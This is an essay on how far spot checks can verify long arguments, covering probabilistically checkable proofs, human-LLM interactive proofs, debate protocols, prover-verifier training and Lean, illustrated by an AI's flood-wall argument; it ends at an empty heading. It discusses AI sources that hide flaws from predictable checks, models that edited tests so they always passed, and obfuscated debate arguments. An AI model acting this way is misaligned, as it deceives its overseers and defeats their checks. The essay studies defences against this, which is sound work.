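For a book of separate claims, the error rate is almost all a reader needs to decide whether to believe them. If 2% of a book's 500 claims are wrong, a reader who believes all of them gains about 10 false beliefs and 490 true ones. But at the same error rate, a proof with 50 steps that depend on one another has a 64% chance of containing a flaw (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if errors are independent), and one flaw can leave the conclusion with no support.

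One batch of work can have both structures. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a sign error invalidated an argument in one of OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers, along with a construction that two other papers relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three, but the mistake gave no reason to withdraw the other 719. A mathematician who had drawn five manuscripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of picking one of the three, and would still have had to find the wrong sign.

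Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make the contrast exact. They study computations that consult an "oracle", a black box such as human judgement or a database. A computation is robust if its output stays the same when up to a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Anyone passing off a false output must then falsify more than that share of the answers, so each random check has a better than ε chance of hitting a false one. The number of checks needed therefore depends on 1/ε and not on the number of answers. If ε is 5%, 59 checks give 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. (The full protocols need more machinery, for example to stop the prover from changing its answers partway through.)

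When the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all, and Chen, Kalai and Xi cite an earlier impossibility proof of this. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. The council could do this for step 7 by asking three hydrologists to estimate the 1% flood and using the middle estimate, so that one bad estimate couldn't push the figure outside the range of the other two. But it would need similar redundancy for every step where an error could overturn the conclusion.

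### Checking a book a few claims at a time

Books seem well suited to spot checks, and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand has tried them at length. The entry *Epistemic Spot Check* on the discussion site LessWrong credits her with the technique of fact-checking a few of a book's claims to gauge the rest. Her *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019) states the technique's underlying assumption that the checked claims are representative of the whole book.

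In *How's That Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming*, she explains that she checked a few of a book's early claims to decide whether to keep reading. That's a sensible way to save time, but authors may take more care over their opening chapters or fill them with uncontroversial background. Because her sample wasn't random, the sampling formulas give no guarantee.

The checks could also miss errors. Van Nostrand confirmed with one quick search that the emperor Valerian died a prisoner of the Persians. The claim that nobody built bigger ships than the Romans until the 15th century looked just as easy to check. She and three other people in a forecasting tournament searched for it, and all four at first accepted it as confirmed. At the last moment she looked up Chinese ships, which had surpassed Roman ones in size about a century before European ships did. She thought to look only because she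 already knew how far ahead of Europe China had been.

More careful checks take longer. Van Nostrand spent 10 to 20 hours thoroughly checking a single paragraph of a published paper. At that rate, checking five paragraphs would take 50 to 100 hours.

Her most instructive case is a pair of books on the collapse of the western Roman empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both passed her checks almost flawlessly, yet they give very different causes for the collapse and hardly discuss each other's. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses it as a cause. A sample can represent the hundreds of separate facts in each book, but the thesis that links them also depends on what the author left out, which a sample of the book's sentences can't show.

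Van Nostrand later criticised her method for favouring claims that were easy to prove over claims that mattered, and for reducing a book to a verdict of trust or don't trust. She began looking for "load bearing" facts, the ones the author's main argument depends on. Harper argues that the empire's peak coincided with unusually favourable weather, and he supports this partly with ice cores, so she asked what an ice core can prove. *ESC Process Notes* describes a further change, in which she gathered several sources on a question before rating any one book's claim about it.

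Choosing steps by their importance can work much better than sampling at random. If a checker has good reason to think that half the risk of a single flaw lies in 5 of the 50 steps, checking those five gives her a 50% chance of catching it, compared with 10% for five steps chosen at random. Random sampling still has the advantage that a source deliberately hiding a flaw can't predict which steps will be checked.

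The prospect of a spot check may also make authors more careful. Van Nostrand mentions an author who, after reading her spot checks, wrote as if she were looking over their shoulder and tried to be more accurate as a result.

### Proofs rewritten so that errors spread

Random checks can work on a linked proof if someone rewrites it first. Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random consistency checks can reveal errors if one chooses the format of the proof carefully. Simply repeating the steps doesn't help, because if the source copies each of 50 steps a thousand times, a flawed step still makes up one fiftieth of the text.

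The usual method relies on polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and in general two different polynomials whose highest power of x is d agree at no more than d points. So if two of them differ at all, they differ almost everywhere. In simplified form, the rewriting of a 50-step proof goes like this:

1. The source turns the proof into numbers, finds a polynomial that passes through them, and writes out its values at 10,000 points.
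2. From those values anyone can calculate a second polynomial, E, which is zero at x = 1 exactly when step 1 is correct, zero at x = 2 exactly when step 2 is correct, and so on.
3. If all 50 steps are correct, E is a multiple of Z = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 50). The source therefore also writes out a polynomial H for which E = Z × H.
4. The checker picks one of the 10,000 points at random and tests whether E equals Z × H there.

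Suppose step 17 is wrong. Then E isn't zero at 17, but Z is, so E and Z × H are different polynomials whatever H the source supplies. If neither contains a power of x above 200, they agree at no more than 200 of the 10,000 points, so one random test exposes the error at least 98% of the time. Reading one random step of the original proof would expose it 2% of the time. The checker also needs random tests to confirm that the source's numbers come from such polynomials. Further layers of encoding reduce the amount she has to read.

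That amount can be very small. In Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, the checker reads 16 bits (zeros or ones), always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with a probability as close to one half as desired. Ten repetitions would leave a false statement with about one chance in a thousand of being accepted. However, the rewritten proof is much longer than the original. Its length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original length, so a million bits become more than a million million million. Later constructions produce much shorter proofs.

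An ordinary prose argument has nothing like this property. If the AI misreads the height of the crest in step 2, the mistake carries into the sum in step 6 and goes no further, so steps 7, 8 and 9 read exactly as they would in a correct argument. Nobody can rewrite the ten steps to spread the error, because the encoding needs an exact rule for when each step is correct, and there is no such rule for deciding whether new housing will add 15 cm to a flood. The nearest everyday equivalent to the encoding is double-entry bookkeeping, which records each payment in two accounts, so an error in one means the totals no longer match.

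Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about such proofs become false when a computation can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement. They instead have two AI systems compete, so that one looks for the other's mistakes and a person may need to judge only a single step. That step is chosen by an opponent who knows where to look, rather than at random. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that this method assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful.

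### A review by someone who makes mistakes

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out what a person can guarantee by checking details when she sometimes gets the checks wrong. A language model, the prover, defends a fixed claim. A human verifier has a limited number of rounds, and in each one she asks for a detail and checks the answer. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds first. She does not need to know how the model arrived at its answer.

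The main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists the J requirements that a conflict-free schedule must meet, such as Lee's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, she draws one requirement at random and checks the model's answer against the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and his panel from 10:15 to 10:45, no answer can pass that check. So if the schedule has any conflict, each correctly performed check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing one, however capable or deceptive the model is.

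The organiser starts with a score of 1. If she performs each check correctly with probability at least c, a flawed schedule passes a round with probability at most 1 − c/J, so she multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c/J) after each pass. She accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate. For a 5% risk, the score must reach 20.

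The first theorem shows that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. While the claim is false, the expected score after a round is never higher than the score before it, so the proof compares the score to the stake of a gambler whose games are all fair or worse. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays such games has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

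Spot checks limit how often false claims are accepted, but that rate isn't the probability that an accepted claim is false. If 90% of the schedules an organiser receives have conflicts, and she accepts 5% of those and all of the schedules without conflicts, then 31% of the schedules she accepts have conflicts.

The second theorem covers true claims. In each round, the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, and the organiser checks it correctly with probability at least c. Over K rounds, a true claim therefore has at least an (a × c)^K chance of acceptance, provided K passes are enough to reach the threshold. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to survive but can also cause a true claim to be rejected.

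For the schedule itself, the guarantee requires more checks than going through every requirement once. Suppose there are 20 requirements and a single conflict, and the organiser never makes a mistake. Each random draw misses the conflict with probability 0.95, so she needs 59 draws to bring the risk of missing it down to 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would find it with certainty. Random draws are less efficient because they repeat requirements, and 59 draws cover only about 19 different ones on average. Small error rates make the method worse. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the organiser checks correctly 98% of the time, she needs 60 passes, and the theorem guarantees a conflict-free schedule only a 16% chance of acceptance.

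In Zhang and colleagues' example of a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks, but she has only 20 rounds. If she prefers to follow up suspicious entries and draws a random requirement in only a fifth of the rounds, the guarantee still holds. However, it assumes no benefit from her hunches, so the number needed rises to 1,663.

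### Tests that a single error can't easily survive

Random checks are much more effective in the other worked example, where each test covers the whole object. The model claims that multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives a third, C. The verifier picks a random list t of twenty zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether this equals C times t. This avoids recalculating all 400 entries of C. If the entry in row 3, column 8 of C is wrong, changing only the eighth number in t from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in row 3, so at least one of the two choices reveals the mistake. Any wrong product therefore fails the test at least half the time.

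Five such tests have a 31/32 chance, or about 97%, of catching a single wrong entry. They take 11,700 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 to calculate the whole product. Recalculating 300 of the 400 entries would take the same number of operations but catch the wrong entry only 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then add human error, assuming that a person given a fixed amount of effort carries out the full multiplication correctly with a probability of 0.938. The full check is exact when done correctly, but with human error it could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, which misses their 5% target. Five random tests reduce this to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Four tests would miss the 5% target, and with six the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products would fall below their 90% target. These results depend on how hard they assume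 each task to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both targets.

Nobody has measured those difficulties in people. The paper's simulations use only language models, with a second model acting as a verifier that could accept, reject or challenge an answer. On 198 difficult science questions, when Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers it accepted without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, against 51.1% for the rest. For a pair of GPT-5.4 models, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For two Gemini models, the gap was small enough to be chance. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model.

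On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's approval was no sign that Sonnet's answer was right. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better: Gemini accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult parts and challenged only what it partly understood. A councillor who questions the AI closely about the survey but accepts the river model without question would be doing the same. But the verifier models didn't draw requirements at random or keep score, so the results aren't evidence for or against the theorems.

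### One judge for each step

In an earlier experiment, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether human participants could judge an argument when each saw only a small piece of it. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

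Each judge saw one step, without the others, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step. The researchers counted a claim as true only if every step in its argument passed. They analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with 2,722 judgements in all. The fullest arguments had about four steps each.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, and under other reasonable ones accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the longer arguments did not do clearly better than single-step ones. Saunders and colleagues note, among other weaknesses, that the experts were Ought employees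 who knew the purpose of the experiment.

Checking more steps would not have caught some of the false claims that passed. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. It was supported by quotations describing them as "rich kids" and "brats", which sounded convincing in isolation. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the text and no short quotation showed it. A judge could therefore examine that step carefully and still pass it. For eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting, judges had overlooked the absence of important evidence.

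Requiring every step to pass also made sound arguments more likely to fail. If judges approve a sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument of four steps passes 66% of the time and one of ten steps only 35%. By the second theorem, long reviews have the same problem.

Later work has changed several parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues set the acceptance threshold before the review begins, whereas Ought tuned its settings afterwards, and they let one verifier ask for more evidence instead of giving her a fixed fragment. Their survey of the field also describes critiques written by AI models, which help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, and training that makes a model's solutions easier for hurried readers to check. Other researchers use AI models to judge individual steps, which makes it practical to check every step and reduces the need to sample. However, a good average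 score can hide systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for the judge's own.

It remains unclear how much of any improvement comes from splitting up an argument and how much from being able to ask questions about it. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two. One group would review a whole argument, a second would check small pieces with the evidence already provided, and a third would check the same pieces but request the evidence as they went. All three would have the same total time, including time spent deciding what to ask.

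## Arguments whose source chooses what can be checked

The council's six checks were easy to predict, so they gave it no protection against a source that deliberately hides a flaw. Anyone could have guessed that councillors would look up the survey and the building rule but wouldn't refit the flood curve.

The earlier calculation allowed for a careful AI and a careless one, with even odds, and six passes raised the probability of a careful one from 0.50 to 0.78. Now replace the careless AI with a strategic one, which somebody has set up to get the wall raised whether or not the town needs it. It always gets steps 1 to 6 right and puts a false number somewhere in the later steps. A careful source still passes all six checks with probability 0.94, and a strategic one always passes, so

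P(careful | six passes) = 0.94 / (0.94 + 1) ≈ 0.48.

The passes slightly lower the council's trust, because a careful source sometimes slips on an easy step and a strategic one never does.

If a council starts by treating a source as equally likely to be careful, careless or strategic, then after six steps pass its checks, the probability that the source is careless drops from 0.33 to 0.12, but the probability that it is strategic rises from 0.33 to 0.45. These changes almost cancel, and the probability that steps 7 to 10 are all correct stays at 0.46.

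One unpredictable check gives the council better evidence about the source than the six predictable ones. After the AI has answered, the council could draw one of steps 7, 8 and 9 by lot and pay a hydrologist to check it. If one of the three is false, a strategic source still passes the check two times in three. With the same even starting odds between a careful source and a strategic one, a seventh pass raises the probability of a careful source from 0.48 to 0.58. A strategic source that expects the lottery can leave something out instead, such as the reservoir upstream, and the hydrologist would then find nothing wrong in any of the three steps.

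Deception can arise without anyone planning it. If developers reward an AI whenever its answer passes their checks, training reinforces whatever passes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that learned to edit the tests for their code so that the tests always passed, instead of solving the problem.

### One check for two claims

An employer wants to hire a candidate only if she did well enough in her last two jobs, taken together, but has time to call only one of her former managers. The candidate knows how both jobs went and wants to be hired either way. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2003) work out which rule would lead an employer in this position to the fewest wrong decisions.

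In their main example, the candidate's performance in each of two jobs is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and she deserves the new job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what she says, the best rule is to ring one manager and hire her if her performance in that job was at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the candidate picks the manager, the employer can cut the error rate to a sixth, but only by raising the standard to 2/3.

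The higher standard is essential. With a standard of t, between 1/2 and 1, the probability of a wrong decision is

(2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)².

The first term covers good candidates with two middling results, whom the employer rejects, and the second covers bad candidates with one excellent result, whom the employer hires. The total is lowest at t = 2/3, where it is 1/6. At t = 1/2 it is 1/4, so an employer who lets the candidate choose which result is checked but keeps the old standard gains nothing from the candidate's knowledge.

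No other rule can bring the error below a sixth. Suppose Ann did well in both jobs, Bea only in the first and Cat only in the second, and the employer wants to hire only Ann. Bea and Cat can both make the same claims as Ann. If the employer rings the first manager and hires Ann, the same call would get Bea hired, and a call to the second manager would do the same for Cat. So under any rule, the probabilities of a wrong decision about each of the three women add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove the bound of a sixth by fitting enough of these trios into the example without overlap.

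Tossing a coin to decide which manager to ring doesn't help this employer. If the candidate states both numbers and the employer checks one at random, every good candidate gets the job. But a bad candidate needs to exaggerate only one number, and the employer misses the exaggeration half the time. Since half of all candidates are bad, the employer again makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

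Tossing a coin to choose which fact to check does help when neither fact is informative by itself. A lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to question only one. Suppose each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, so that 10 of the 100 possible pairs agree. Without a coin, the best rule gets 9 of the 100 pairs wrong. If the lawyer has to state both testimonies and the judge checks one at random, a lawyer whose witnesses agree must misreport one of them. The judge catches the lie half the time, and so makes 5 mistakes on average.

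If the lawyer claims instead that the testimonies agree, the check becomes worthless. The claim is false for 90 of the 100 pairs, and a lying lawyer can report one testimony truthfully and say that the other matches it. Checking one testimony at random would let through 45 false claims on average, while rejecting every such claim unheard would wrongly reject only the 10 true ones. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with three or more possible values, no rule does better than rejecting the claim unheard.

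Technical arguments often include a claim that two figures agree. The AI might tell the council that its river model gives a level of 4.75 m for the 1968 flood, the same as the recorded level. The council can confirm the recorded level from the brass plate on the mill. But an AI with a bad model, or no model, could have copied that level and presented it as the model's result.

### Features that the seller recommends

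In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) study a seller who can influence which feature of a product a buyer inspects. Each feature is good or bad, the buyer has time to check only one, and the seller wants the sale whatever the product's quality. If the buyer couldn't check anything, nothing the seller said could affect the sale, because she would always say whatever sold best. With one check available, she can usefully name the best features, and the buyer can sensibly check one of them even though he knows she named them to make the sale.

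One of their examples has four features. The number of good ones is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the product is worth that number to the buyer. A check then means different things depending on who chose the feature:

| Feature checked | Chance that it is good | Average value if good | Average value if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| The seller's best | 80% | 2.5 | 0 |

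When the seller chooses which feature to have tested, a pass is weaker evidence that the product is good, and a failure is stronger evidence that it is bad, because the seller would choose the best feature and the others would be no better. Likewise, if the AI made six steps easy for the council to check, finding them all correct is weaker evidence for the argument, and finding a mistake in one is stronger evidence against it.

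The buyer can gain more by following the seller's recommendation than by checking a random feature. At a price of 1.20, his average gain is 1.04 if he checks her best feature and 0.90 if he checks a random one. At a price of 1.67, his gain is the same either way, but the seller's chance of a sale is still 80% if he checks her best feature, compared with 50% for a random one. Above that price, the buyer would do better to check a feature the seller hadn't named, so she has to recommend her best two or three and let him pick among them.

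Ball and Gao also prove a limit on what one check can do. A seller with nine good features out of ten can send the same message as a seller with ten, and on average a single check misses her bad feature at least nine times in ten. She will therefore make a sale at least 90% as often as the seller with the perfect product, however the buyer responds to her message.

### A card game with a known right answer

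In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), Burdea, Montero and Sefton had 192 students play a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's model for 30 rounds. In each round a sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver saw one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned 50p whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned 50p for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. In half the sessions the sender chose which card to show, and in the other half the receiver chose.

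Senders told the truth about fewer than a fifth of their bad hands. If a bad hand included a 7, 8 or 9, they usually reported that card truthfully and inflated the other one enough to claim a good hand. They did this 79% of the time when they chose the card to be checked and 61% of the time when receivers chose it.

The two versions of the game used the same 1,440 hands, so their results are easy to compare:

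| Hand | Number of hands | Accepted when senders chose the card | Accepted when receivers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with a 7 or higher | 218 | 68% | 44% |
| Bad, with nothing above 6 | 591 | 14% | 23% |
| Good, with a 7 or higher | 580 | 87% | 88% |
| Good, with nothing above 6 | 51 | 43% | 69% |

Receivers made the right decision 76.7% of the time when senders chose which card to reveal and 78.2% when receivers chose, a difference that could be due to chance. Two opposite effects almost cancelled out. When senders chose, they nearly always showed their higher card, so receivers rarely saw the lie and wrongly accepted about 52 more of the bad hands with a high card than when receivers chose. But senders with nothing above a 6 had no impressive card to show, and receivers wrongly accepted about 53 fewer of those hands. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim only 65% of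 the time. They often turned over a middling card, found that it matched the claim, and accepted the hand.

Receivers could have made better use of the power to choose which card to check. Against these senders, the best simple rule was to check the higher claim and accept only if it was true, it was at least 7, and the sender called the hand good. This rule would have been right 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a similar rule when senders chose the card. So most of the accuracy that receivers lost came from using a poor standard, and relatively little came from letting the sender choose.

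The result is less reassuring for the council than it looks, because the council knows less than the receivers did. A receiver who saw a 7 knew that there was exactly one other card and that any number from 1 to 9 was equally likely, so she could work out how high a card to demand. The council doesn't know how many facts bear on the height of a wall, and nobody can tell it how often AIs put false numbers in river models.

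### Letting an opponent choose the step

If the council can't pick the right step to check, a rival AI might, as in the debates between two AIs that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI has written a long program and a second AI criticises it. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function line by line, and the critic picks out a line that relies on a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the argument by looking up a version number, without understanding the program.

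The result still depends on the judgement of the person who decides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. They found that tactics such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. That may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had already swayed an AI judge.

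In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a deeper problem, which they call obfuscated arguments, from their 2020 tests with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A quick test proves it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A debater who claims it is prime can pick some number X and say that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim into smaller ranges, and almost every range that anyone checks will contain no factor.

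The river model could contain a flaw hidden in the same way. Imagine that it has 2,000 settings, such as the roughness of each stretch of bank. A second AI concludes from past floods that the figure of 5.15 m is half a metre too high. Something in the model must be wrong, but the second AI can't identify the error. It can only tell the council that each setting has a small chance of being wrong, which is also true of a sound model.

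Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than finding factors. But they thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they found no way to distinguish these from honest ones. To build one, the debater chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater asserts that claim, uses it to support the answer, and then defends it in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has made several false claims from which almost anything follows.

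A judge can't recognize such an argument by its length and complexity, because honest arguments can be just as long. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 steps, with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that listeners can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. The opponent was supposed to do better than a random check, but adds nothing in these cases.

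### Debates that penalise fragile arguments

One remedy is to make the source write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge, so that it can't hide anything in a summary. Doubly-efficient debate, the earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires this. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

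Prover-estimator debate instead makes the critic's job easier. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies.

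This deals with the RSA example. The dishonest prover might split the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Exactly one of the claims is false. The estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and give no chance to all 100 being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimator was then off by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing.

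A dishonest estimator could use the same trick on a sound argument. It could give each step of a correct 100-step proof a 99% chance of being right and the whole proof no chance, and the honest prover would again have only tiny errors to point out. So the protocol accepts only stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct arguments, and suggest that AIs could prove mathematical subclaims by machine and use debate for the rest.

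The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover can answer every subclaim it raises and that the person judges the last one correctly. It holds only on average over many questions, so the answer about any particular wall could still be wrong. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs it using the true answers, which isn't a practical way to build one. Developers would have to hope that training finds it. Such proofs are also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

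Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol that gives a guarantee for each question. The critic can either choose a subclaim to pursue or show that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the source loses. In their example, an AI argues that most published papers support an assumption by claiming that two thirds of them do. If most of them don't, the AI must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who checks one of the papers it counted as supportive at random will catch a lie at least a quarter of the time, because 1/6 is a quarter of 2/3. If the AI claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single lie could change the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

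The chances multiply when an argument has several layers. If the critic has a one-in-four chance of following the lie at each of three levels, it has a one-in-64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. This is low, but a complete search would cover almost a million claims if there were 99 subclaims at every level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions.

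By this standard, steps 7 to 10 of the flood-wall argument aren't especially fragile, even though the conclusion needs all of them. There are only four, so if one is false, checking one at random finds it a quarter of the time. The difficulty is in step 8, where the model has 2,000 settings. If a mistake in any one of them could move the river level by half a metre, the AI should lose the debate even if its model is right. If it would take mistakes in 200 of them, checking one at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding a mistake. The council could reasonably ask the AI which of these cases applies to its model before asking whether the settings are correct.

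### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train the source to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky one writes wrong solutions that look right, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell them apart. The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice against a source that tries to mislead it. If the training fully succeeds, the verifier accepts all the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the solutions also became easier for people to evaluate.

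But the model that learned to be checkable got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) also argue that this kind of game has important theoretical limitations.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. On a set of school problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the pair got 56.9%, while a model they trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that part of this gap may exist because the older method gave its model no room to reason before writing the solution. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people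 found the results easier to check.

Dividing the work also creates a problem for the reader, but only if she can't check every line. The translator is given the answer before it writes the argument, much like the model that worked backwards from a hint to the value it needed, and its task is to make that answer convincing. Kim and Lee's training does penalise the translator when it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. That penalty requires knowing the right answers, which Kim and Lee have for the school problems but nobody has for the heights of flood walls.

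## Machine-checked proofs and what is still taken on trust

Mathematicians can ask an AI for a proof that a program checks line by line, instead of training the AI to write for a weaker reader. These programs, called proof assistants, make it very hard for a dishonest source to hide a false inference. The reader doesn't need to trust whoever found the proof, but she still has to trust the program and accept its axioms. Somebody also has to confirm that the statement it checked is the one the author meant.

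### What Lean checks

Lean, which dates from 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians have taken up most widely. A Lean proof comes about in four steps:

1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, with an exact definition of every term. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof, often using "tactics", which are routines that search for the next few inferences.
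3. Lean turns the result into elementary inferences.
4. A small program called the kernel compares every inference with fixed rules and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

Only the kernel has to be reliable. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, note that an error in whatever finds a proof can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. A long proof, like the counterexample to Euler's conjecture, is then equally good whoever offers it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as relieving a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify everything she relies on. In it, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians most like being able to work with people they have never met.

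Lean could confirm the sum in step 6, which the town council can already check with a calculator, but it couldn't prove anything about how high the river will rise.

### The checker and the axioms

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which claims that a simple procedure on whole numbers always ends at 1. The proof exploited a kernel bug and did not disprove the conjecture. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

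Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. The false proof had also passed an independent checker, but that checker was a week out of date. Its developers had already fixed the separate bug that let the proof through, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected it.

AI has made such bugs easier to find and raised the worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly told to. He still supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI, in building a new kernel and proving it consistent, so that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction.

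*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists the assumptions behind that consistency proof. The proof relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the consistency of a form of set theory. It doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns the kernel into a running program. To guard against those bugs, Breitner had AI translate the kernel into a second programming language. A reader can now recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others using one command.

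No kernel can justify the axioms. According to *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), earlier work had established that Lean's rules are free of contradiction exactly if standard set theory remains so when we add the assumption that infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. A reader who already trusts ordinary mathematics therefore has to trust only a little more. An author can also add axioms or mark a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", but Lean will list both on request.

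### Whether the statement matches the claim

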